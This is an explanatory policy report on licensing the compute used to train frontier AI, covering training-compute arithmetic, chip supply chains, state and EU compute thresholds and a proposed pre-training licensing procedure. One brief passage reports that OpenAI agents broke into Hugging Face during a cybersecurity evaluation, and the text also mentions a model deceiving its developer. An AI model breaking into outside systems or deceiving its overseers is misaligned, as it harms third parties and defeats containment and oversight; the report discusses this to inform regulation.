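# Licensing the Computing Power Used to Train Frontier AI: Design, Incentives, Industry Opposition and Retaliation

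## Training compute, the firms that supply it, and what a license is

Compute licensing is a proposed form of AI regulation in which a company would need the government's permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, or "compute". The proposal relies on the fact that the most capable models are trained in very large buildings full of very expensive chips, and that only a handful of firms can make the chips or afford to fill the buildings.

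### What a training run consists of

A model is a long list of numbers, often many billions of them, that turn an input (a question, say) into an output. The numbers start out random. During training a program runs data through the model, measures how far off the predictions are, and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the next predictions come out less wrong. Then it does the same thing again, an enormous number of times. *Training compute* is the total count of arithmetic operations in all of this. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. (FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a speed.)

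Four quantities fix the total:

$$C = N \times s \times u \times T$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $s$ the peak speed of each in FLOP/s, $u$ the fraction of that peak which the run actually achieves, and $T$ the running time in seconds. Take 20,000 of Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023, with a peak of roughly $10^{15}$ FLOP/s each, and assume that the run achieves 40 percent of it. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP then takes about 145 days. Five times as many chips would bring that down to a month. ($10^{26}$ is also the size above which a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, made developers report their runs.)

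*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a 20,000-chip cluster announced by Amazon's cloud business would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. The chips in a cluster constantly exchange results, so operators connect them with very fast links and usually keep them on one site with its own cooling plant and power supply. Sites have since grown much larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a planned OpenAI data center of 1.2 gigawatts and a planned Meta one in Louisiana of more than 2 gigawatts, very roughly 50 and 80 times the draw of the Amazon cluster.

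The same chips also run finished models for customers, which is called inference, and most AI computing is used for inference rather than training. Amazon's cloud business once put inference at 90 percent of its workload. A regulator who counts a company's chips can therefore learn what the company could train, but not whether it is training a model or which one.

### From chip designer to developer

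Nvidia leads the design of AI chips. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names AMD and Broadcom as the other large American designers. Broadcom develops custom chips with big data-center operators such as Google. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the largest supplier's share of AI accelerators in 2025 at about 86 percent, based on analysts' estimates.

Nvidia has no chip factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. TSMC also does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

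Server makers then mount the chips on boards and the boards in racks. Dell and Supermicro sell servers under their own names, and contract manufacturers like Foxconn and Quanta assemble many of them. Distributors and resellers such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro supply buyers who do not order from the manufacturer. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* describes this part of the supply chain as much harder to trace than the rest, and places its plants in Asia, the United States and countries near the data centers, such as Mexico. This complicates any scheme that has to track a chip from factory to owner.

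Most of the finished machines go to companies that rent them out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63 percent of the cloud market, and specialists such as Crusoe, IREN and GMI Cloud have grown up alongside them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which is based on scraped public sources and describes its map as incomplete, places these three specialists near the upstream end of the industry, with TSMC and Broadcom. The developers at the end of the chain are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and a number of Chinese companies.

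Some firms have several roles at once. Google co-designs chips, rents out computing power and trains frontier models on its own machines, while most developers rely on other companies' data centers. Requiring cloud providers to check their customers would therefore do little to control the training that Google and Meta do on their own machines. Chip ownership is also concentrated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes an estimate that a single AI company may own between 10 and 40 percent of the world's data-center AI chips at any given time.

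### Why regulators look to compute

A model's capability roughly tracks the compute used to train it. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as training compute, data and model size grow, a regularity they call scaling laws. Developers have responded by spending more on compute. According to figures that Sastry and colleagues use, the training compute of notable systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold over 13 years. The computing power that a dollar buys took two years or more to double, so much of the growth came from buying more chips. But training compute is only a loose proxy for danger, because scaling laws predict average error and are a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular task.

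The practical case is stronger. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute has four properties which together make it easier to govern than anything else that goes into a model. Large amounts of it are detectable. It is excludable, meaning that its holder can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable. And few firms make it. They rate the other inputs, and the trained model that comes out, on the same four properties:

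| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Made by few | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but they rest on a clear difference between chips and algorithms or data. Once someone has published an algorithm or a dataset, anyone can copy it for free, and deleting the original changes little. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A chip, by contrast, is in one place and does one customer's work at a time, and whoever holds it can cut off a user, if necessary by unplugging it. Chips are also easy to count, and their number and published speed can be used in the formula above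 to calculate an upper limit on what a cluster could train in a month.

The last column of the table shows the reason for acting before training rather than afterward. A finished model is a file that thieves can steal or its developer can post online, and a copy runs on so little hardware that nobody can reliably find all the copies.

Detectability has the most obvious gaps. Sastry and colleagues concede that an operator could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, although nobody had shown this for an AI supercomputer when they wrote. They also point out that a satellite picture of a building does not reveal which models are inside, so the owner has to report them.

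Concentration needs a closer look, because it varies so much along the chain. Akimitsu measures it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use:

$$\mathrm{HHI} = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

where $s_i$ is the market share of firm $i$. A monopoly scores 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. The most advanced lithography scores 10,000. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, equivalent to 1.2 firms, and the fast memory in AI chips 4,174, or 2.4 firms. Cloud computing comes out at 1,410, about seven firms, and the use of frontier models at 1,150, about nine (the figure for models comes from one platform that routes requests between them, so it is rough).

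The most concentrated parts of the supply chain are in Taiwan and the Netherlands, where a domestic American license does not apply and the US government uses export controls and diplomacy instead. Cloud companies and developers are the least concentrated part, but a US agency could license many of them directly. The equivalent of seven or nine firms is still a small caseload by most licensing offices' standards.

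The concentration is also not permanent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says this whole approach is contingent on it, and cites conflicting assessments of China. According to one, China's chip industry is generations behind in key segments; according to another, Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, so any erosion would probably be gradual, but the bottleneck might be gone if a licensing scheme took a decade to set up.

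### What a license is, and what it could cover

People in this debate use "licensing" loosely to mean almost any duty on developers. The law has several instruments, which differ in how strict they are and how they work.

Notification is the mildest form of regulation. A bank that takes in a large cash deposit reports it to the Treasury and carries on. Under registration, a person or firm goes on an official list. The owner of a drone heavier than 250 grams gives the Federal Aviation Administration a name and address and gets a number back, but the agency doesn't judge whether the owner should fly. Certification adds a test against a written standard, often by a private body, as when a laboratory checks a toaster for electrical safety and lets the manufacturer print the laboratory's mark on it. A license is permission that someone must have before starting. A driver's license shows the main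 powers this gives the state, which can refuse the license, attach conditions (glasses, no driving at night) and take it away. Under prohibition, no one can apply for permission. American manufacturers may not sell lead paint for use in homes, however carefully they propose to make it.

A developer that needs a license cannot begin training until the authority grants one, while a developer that only has to notify or register can begin without waiting for a response. Some laws fall in between. For example, companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and then wait for a set period, usually 30 days, after which they may go ahead unless the government objects.

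Certification needs a standard to certify against, and the standards for frontier AI are thin. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes the science of evaluating AI systems as very much in its infancy and notes that leading developers still discover safety problems after release. Licensing has the same problem, although an official who may refuse a license on broad grounds can act without a finished standard. That discretion is useful if the danger is real but worrying if the official is wrong or biased.

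A license can also cover different things. A government could license the developer, much as it charters a bank, by assessing whether the company is fit to do this work. It could license each training run, as a city issues a permit for each building. It could license the release of a finished model, as in drug approval. Or it could license the inputs, meaning chips, servers and rented access to them, as the law controls who may deal in explosives.

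Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how several of these could fit together. Microsoft would hold a license for the data center, and OpenAI would apply for another to train a model there and a third to offer the finished model to customers. He also describes versions with fewer licenses, such as a single license, issued before development starts, with conditions that apply throughout, or a license required only for release, which would depend on how the company trained the model.

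The choice of what to license determines which failures the law can prevent. A release license comes too late if someone steals the model from a badly secured cluster during training, or if the developer uses it internally and never releases it. A license for each training run covers both cases but could delay every run. Licensing the developer is less burdensome but relies on the company's judgment between reviews. Input licensing can stop a developer that never applies for a license, since it would struggle to get the chips, but it puts duties on firms that train no frontier models themselves. American law already has one form of input licensing, the export license for advanced chips.

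### The 2023 proposal and the law in December 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the idea to Congress on May 16, 2023, in testimony before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he suggested that the government consider "licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. He later proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke such licenses. He said a compute threshold would be the easiest to define, though he would prefer one based on capabilities, which is harder to set but more accurate. IBM's Christina Montgomery, who also testified, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation. Georgetown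 University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology lists its first pillar as a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), described the same requirement as a duty to "register" with that body, so the two terms are not always kept distinct.

As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a license to train an AI model, although some companies waited for informal federal approval before releasing models that year. In September, President Trump and the heads of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes several competing bills and drafts, with proposals ranging from mandatory incident reports to Senator Bernie Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence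 (AI beyond human level). It reports no clear consensus on which could become law.

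## What triggers the duty: compute thresholds and registration laws

A law that covers only the most powerful models needs a test for which models those are, and developers must be able to apply it before they start training. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all use training compute, with a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP in the EU and $10^{26}$ in the three states. Above the threshold, they require registration, reports or audits. These requirements fall well short of a license, but a licensing statute would need the same kind of trigger and would face the same problems.

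### Counting the operations

There are two ways to arrive at the number. A developer can start from the hardware, as with the 20,000 H100s earlier. Take 100,000 chips with a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s each, running at 40 percent of the peak for 90 days:

$$C = 100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 3.1 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This cluster performs $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations every second, so it passes $10^{25}$ in about 3 days and $10^{26}$ in about 29. Because a run crosses these thresholds so soon after it starts, an authority that wants advance notice has to go by the compute that the developer plans to use.

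The developer can also start from the model. Most of the arithmetic in a large language model consists of multiplying parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by the data and adding up the results. That makes two operations per parameter for every token, the word fragment in which these models process text. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. With $P$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, the total is roughly

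$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, just under the American line. With 17 trillion tokens it would be just over. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only those count.)

The developer chooses both quantities before training starts, so it can do this calculation in advance. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that companies have to do it anyway to budget for chips. The hardware formula is more useful to outsiders. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can estimate the compute without looking at the model or the data.

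The two methods can give different totals for the same model. Chips that spend a week on a failed experiment perform arithmetic that $6PD$ does not count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, reports that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge and varied body of data.

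A recital in the EU's AI Act also counts the computing power used for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and for generating synthetic data. The California statute, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) and "other material modifications". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording.

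Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, that developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the total. The 1 percent figure is out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite industry observers who put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent of a model's training budget and expect the share to rise. Counting those stages can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. If a developer uses $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP on pre-training and another 15 percent of that amount afterward, the total is $1.04 \times 10^{26}$, which is above California's threshold, but the model would fall below it by Heim and Koessler's method.

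Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions that a statute would have to settle. When a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? If a model goes on learning while customers use it, is that training? If a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, is a new model built on that design also covered, even if it is cheap to train? They worry that each question has several reasonable answers, so two states could answer differently and a model could be covered in one but not in the other. California and New York have avoided the most obvious conflict by adopting identical definitions, but neither definition mentions restarts or synthetic data, and each state has a different agency to interpret it.

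### What the laws require

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first threshold of this kind in October 2023. According to Heim and Koessler, companies had to notify the government if they were developing or planning to develop a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights (the file of trained parameters) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find what harm it can do.

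The order also covered computing clusters, regardless of their use. The threshold was a peak speed of $10^{20}$ FLOP/s in one data center, the same speed as the 100,000-chip cluster above. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have turned these duties into quarterly reports on plans for the next six months. The department never issued a final rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

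State laws kept the $10^{26}$ threshold. California wrote it into SB 53 in September 2025, and New York adopted it in the final version of its RAISE Act. Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The legal news site Mondaq describes California's law as the model for the Illinois act.

All three states distinguish two kinds of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or begun to train a model above the threshold. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

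| Law | Trigger | What the developer must file, and with whom | By when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over $10^{25}$ FLOP | Notification and serious-incident reports to the European Commission | Notification within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Over $10^{26}$; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services; safety framework and model reports on the company's website | Incidents within 15 days; summaries every three months; model report by the day of release | Up to $1 million per violation |
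| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but to an office in the Department of Financial Services; also a disclosure statement, which serves as registration | Incidents within 72 hours; registration by January 1, 2027, then every two years | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations; $1,000 a day for failing to register |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Incident reports to the state emergency agency and the attorney general; published safety framework, model reports and audit summary | Incidents within 72 hours; yearly audits from 2028 | Civil penalties, which the attorney general may seek |
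| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Over $10^{26}$, including planned runs | Plans, security measures and test results to the Commerce Department | Quarterly, under the proposed rule | Those of the Defense Production Act |

Article 52 of the AI Act sets the European deadline, and Article 101 sets the fine. Providers above the threshold must also evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risks they find, and secure the model and the machines it runs on.

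The revoked order required companies to report their plans, which none of the state laws do. A company in California counts as a frontier developer once it starts a run it intends to take past $10^{26}$, but it doesn't have to file anything about that run until it releases the model. Its quarterly summaries cover risks from models it uses internally. An incident during training would trigger a report, though the definition of an incident is narrow. A theft of the weights counts only if it results in death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer counts only if it does so outside a test and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

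New York's registration requirement looks more like a license at first sight. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, three contacts, and its owners. A private company lists everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more or has held one in the past five years, while a publicly traded company lists only holders of 50 percent or more.

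But the act gives the office no power to turn a company down. The statement doesn't have to mention models, data centers or planned training unless the office uses its authority to ask for more. The act therefore produces a public list of companies but no list of training runs. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

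The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) has opened a portal for these filings and set quarterly deadlines for the risk summaries. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Letitia James, announced an enforcement unit on November 17. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register. A state spokesperson declined to tell reporters how the state would deal with companies that don't register.

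The penalty for failing to register would do little to deter any of these companies. A fine of $1,000 a day is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. At the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assume for renting an H100, $1,000 would rent 23 chips for a day. Larger fines apply to missing or false documents and unreported incidents, but the first such fine, at $1 million, is still only 0.2 percent of the minimum revenue. Publicity and scrutiny from the attorney general may be stronger deterrents.

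In both California and New York, the civil penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A company with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations must publish a basic report on the model and tell the state about incidents, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

The revenue test is meant to protect startups. A California State Assembly committee analysis gives that reason for an earlier version, set at $100 million. But revenue is an odd measure of size in this industry. A laboratory can raise several billion dollars from investors and spend most of it on chips before it sells anything. It would then stay off New York's register while training a model as large as any registered developer's.

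Only Illinois adds an outside check: from January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must have an independent auditor examine its models' risks and its safeguards every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit. According to Mondaq, the duty to publish a safety framework starts on the same date, although The Paypers reports that the act as a whole takes effect at the start of 2027.

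### How many models will cross the line

When Illinois passed its law, only a handful of models had exceeded $10^{26}$ FLOP. Mondaq cites unnamed analysts who project that about 30 models will have done so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The European threshold is ten times lower, at $10^{25}$. At the past growth rate, a doubling every six months, training compute increases tenfold in 20 months. If developers across the field keep to that pace, the number of models above $10^{25}$ at any date should be close to the number above $10^{26}$ after another 20 months. The projection for 2030 then implies more than 200 models above the European threshold by sometime in 2028 or early 2029. This rough estimate could be wrong if developers' compute grows at different rates.

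Falling prices push the count up as well. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the compute cost $70 million for a $10^{26}$ run and $7 million for a $10^{25}$ run. They call their rental price rather optimistic, and their total also implies that the chips run at about 70 percent of peak. At 40 percent, the figure used in the worked example, the larger run costs about $125 million. If prices keep falling as they have, the same run might cost less than $20 million by 2030. Many more companies, some universities and most governments can afford that.

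The licensing office's caseload would depend on whether it licenses companies or training runs. If it licensed companies, it would have only the five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan count at the frontier. If the number of models grew from 30 to 200 in three years, there would be more than 50 new ones a year, so an office that licensed each training run would have to decide about one case a week. It might have to decide many more if developers also applied for runs that they later abandoned.

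### Does compute still track danger?

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a measure because better ones are much harder to take, but they call it "a very crude proxy for risk". This is partly because prediction error is a poor guide to particular abilities. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well a society's institutions can cope with an attack.

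The oldest complaint about compute thresholds is that algorithms keep improving. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. At that rate, a result that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today will take $10^{25}$ in about two and a half years, and a company could then match one of today's covered models while staying well below the American threshold.

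How much this undermines the law depends on the law's purpose. The leading developers use better algorithms and more compute at the same time, so a fixed threshold still covers the first model to reach a new level of ability, but it misses models that reach that level later with less compute. The article argues that the delay is still useful because it gives researchers and governments time to study a dangerous capability and prepare defenses before it spreads. That is a good argument for a reporting duty, but a much weaker one for a license meant to keep a capability out of the wrong hands, since the license would do so for only a couple of years.

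Compute spent after training is the more serious problem. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Its results improve when it reasons for longer, which uses more inference compute, and none of the laws in the table counts inference compute. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Within a few months its successor, o3-mini, had matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that neither small model probably crossed $10^{26}$. Developers can also have dozens or hundreds of small models work on a task together, and thresholds that apply to single models don't cover the combination.

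Heim and Koessler recognized in 2024 that refinements after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They proposed allowing for this when setting the threshold and testing models with the refinements in place. This works if the gain is roughly the same for every model, but less well if customers can change the same model's performance by paying for more or less thinking time.

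In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version of the act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. At the prices above, that is between $4 \times 10^{24}$ and $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, far below the general threshold. Hochul and the legislature had agreed to amend the act, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the final version on March 27, 2026. That version has no distillation clause, so a distilled model now counts only if its own training passes $10^{26}$ FLOP.

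A developer couldn't avoid the thresholds by spreading a training run over several data centers, because the definitions cover the total number of operations, wherever the chips are. (Doing so would have avoided the executive order's cluster reports, which applied to machines in a single data center.) Dividing the run between companies might work. Suppose one firm trains a model with $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and a second buys it and trains it further with $5 \times 10^{25}$. The finished model is over the threshold, but California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and on a plain reading neither firm has.

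New York's act defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which should cover two firms that planned together to split the compute between them. California's act does not define the word. Both states add up the revenue of affiliated companies, yet neither has a rule for adding up their compute. A licensing statute could include one in a single sentence.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect companies to stop just short of the line, and regulators to respond with time-consuming audits. Heim and Koessler think compute is hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it gets a weaker model. That is true of large cuts, but a developer that stops at $9.9 \times 10^{25}$ gives up almost nothing at first. If the leaders' training compute then grows fourfold in a year, a company that stays under the line all year ends up with a quarter of what they have. So this kind of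 gaming is mainly an option for companies that are already some way behind.

### Filters, movable lines and rules for companies

Heim and Koessler's main reply is that a compute threshold should only be a first filter. The authority would use it to identify models that deserve a closer look, and evaluations of what those models can do would then determine the safeguards. Other fields work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it does a full ecological risk assessment, and the EU's Digital Services Act identifies the largest online platforms by their number of users.

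This is a convincing answer to the charge that thresholds catch too much, since the developer of a harmless model that crosses the line faces only some paperwork and a round of tests. But it doesn't address the models that the filter misses, such as o3-mini and distilled models, which nobody evaluates under the law because they don't cross the threshold.

Heim and Koessler say that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties, and that stricter duties call for higher thresholds. A developer that must wait for permission loses time and money even if its model turns out to be harmless. By their reasoning, a government that requires registration at $10^{26}$ should require a license only at a higher threshold, or only after a test has turned up something worrying. But they accept precautions that start automatically at the threshold, provided the developer can drop them later if they prove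 unnecessary.

Legislators can also allow the threshold to be changed later. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend changes. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. But only the legislature can change the threshold. New York's office may recommend updates in its annual report, starting in 2028. The European Commission can amend its threshold by itself, through a delegated act.

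It isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. Regulators might lower it because better algorithms make a given amount of compute more dangerous, or raise it because the number of covered models is growing, particularly if most of them prove safe. If training compute grows fourfold a year, an agency that wanted to cover only models within a fixed distance of the frontier would have to raise the threshold tenfold every 20 months. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that regulators have the expertise to keep updating it, and add that updating won't help if training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do.

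An alternative is to regulate models by capability directly, as Sam Altman preferred in his Senate testimony. Existing law partly allows for this. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than $10^{25}$ FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds, and the provider of a model above that threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. According to Mondaq, a 2026 executive order by President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models that gives no compute figure and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers.

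Capability is a poor trigger for a duty that begins before training, because there is nothing yet to test. Dangerous abilities may emerge partway through a training run, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that this is when they are hardest to assess. They also argue that if finding a dangerous capability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one. Less testing would leave the public less informed, because it currently depends on the companies' own tests for most of what it knows about these risks.

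They propose regulating companies instead of trying to define models. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies with banks, whose products change quickly and can become risky overnight if internal procedures fail, and contrast both with drug makers, whose products stay the same after they leave the factory. Regulating the whole company would also cover dangers that are not properties of any model, such as a foreign government stealing a badly guarded algorithm or an employee sabotaging the safety systems. The list of leading companies also changes more slowly than the list of leading models, so the law would need fewer revisions.

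A test based on a company's spending deals with several of the problems above. Small models, distilled models and long thinking times no longer create gaps, because the duty can apply to everything a covered company does. The test also covers a laboratory with billions in funding and no sales.

Yet measuring dollars instead of operations doesn't remove the counting problems. The sample definition covers research meant to produce models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company like Google does a lot of AI research that may or may not fit this description, and its own accountants would decide what counts. A cloud provider can confirm how many chips a customer used, but a company's research budget appears only in its own books.

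A $1 billion spending threshold would also miss some large training runs. At $125 million for $10^{26}$ FLOP, a company could spend $500 million on compute, train a model at four times the state threshold, and stay outside the law if its other research costs were modest. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the number only as an illustration, and they mention triggers that combine several tests. The state laws already combine tests, but most of their duties require both high compute and high revenue. A law that applied to companies above either a compute threshold or a spending threshold would leave fewer gaps but cover more companies.

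A spending test may well be enough for a license that a company holds, like a bank charter. Licensing each training run requires more than that, because a large developer starts many runs a year, most of them small experiments, and the authority has to say in advance which ones need permission. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize the use of compute but concede that nobody has yet devised a better trigger based on the model itself.

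## Approval before training: from application to revocation

A compute threshold determines which developers need permission to train. A licensing law must also specify how they apply, on what grounds an official can refuse, and what the official can do if the training run goes badly. No American agency has licensed a training run, so the procedure exists only in proposals, most of which borrow from the approval of aircraft and drugs.

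### Why approval might have to come before training

A license required at release can be based on tests of the finished model, but release may be too late. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing it. And models spread quickly, through theft or open publication, to people who ignore the safeguards. Dangerous abilities can appear, and a model can be stolen, before release, while the model is still in the developer's own data center.

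The paper has 24 authors, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They expect voluntary certification to fall short without government intervention and describe two stronger options. A supervisory authority could find and punish developers that break safety standards, or the government could license "the deployment and potentially the development" of frontier AI. The authority would act after a violation, while a license would require the developer to show beforehand that it meets the standards. The paper doesn't choose between them, and it warns against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly.

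Models do a lot before release, which weakens the case for licensing only release. That case is that training alone harms nobody if the developer guards the cluster well, and that a security rule with inspections could ensure this without an official having to predict what the model will be able to do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation the previous month. A license for public release would not necessarily have covered those agents, because they were being tested. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded by asking for a pending federal bill to include rules on containing models.

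### The stages of a license

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out the most detailed procedure. The procedure is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's type certification, in which the agency approves an aircraft's design before the manufacturer can sell the aircraft. Suppose a developer wants to train a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, the $3.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP run calculated earlier.

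The process begins while the model is still being planned. Aircraft makers brief the FAA on a new design well before they apply, so that both sides know which features the existing rules don't cover. An AI developer could use similar talks to find out whether its planned training run needs a license and which tests will take longest to prepare.

The developer next applies for what *Certified Safe* calls a Training Authorization. The application describes the model, gives a timeline for training, and estimates how the model's capabilities will progress. The regulator also verifies that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. Security measures are needed before training starts because a thief can copy even a partly trained model.

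The capability estimates are the least reliable part of the application, because scaling laws predict particular abilities poorly. But a wrong forecast is still useful to a regulator, because it shows that the developer understands its model less well than it claimed.

The regulator can then refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. For the 90-day run, it might cap the total compute, specify the site, limit the number of employees who can copy the weights, and require the developer to stop training if a test result far exceeds the forecast.

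During the run, the regulator monitors training and the developer tests saved copies of the model, known as checkpoints. Suppose the license requires a test at $10^{25}$ FLOP and again each time the total doubles. With this cluster, the tests would fall on about days 3, 6, 12, 23 and 46, with a final one when the run ends on day 90. A two-week evaluation of any of the first three checkpoints would still be running when the next test was due, so the early tests would have to be automatic. The later tests are far enough apart for outside experts to take part.

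During training, the two sides also agree on a Certification Basis, the list of requirements the model must meet before release, and plan experiments to test each one. A requirement might be that the model can't help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and the experiment might have volunteers attempt harmless stand-ins for the steps involved. Writing the list at this stage lets the regulator account for what it learns from the checkpoints.

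It also means that the developer spends about $390 million on this run, at Heim and Koessler's rental price, before it knows the terms of release. If the regulator discovers a serious problem on day 90, refusing release would cost a company that had followed every instruction that entire sum, so the regulator will be reluctant to refuse. Setting the main requirements before training would help, but officials would have to write them without having seen the model.

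After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card stating the conditions of legal use, along with instructions for the safety and security measures that must continue afterward. Anderljung and colleagues' standards also allow for conditional approval, where a model might be released only with extra training to refuse risky requests.

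A developer could still skip this stage by using the model only within the company. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment as the first of five challenges and gives internal use as its example. A model that writes code or runs experiments for its developer may have access to valuable systems long before any customer uses it.

#### Changes, suspension and appeal

Developers update their models constantly, and an agency that reviewed every update in full would have little time for other work. It would need a rule for which changes require a new review. A sensible rule would cover changes that weaken a model's safeguards as well as changes that make it more capable, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals without making it any more capable.

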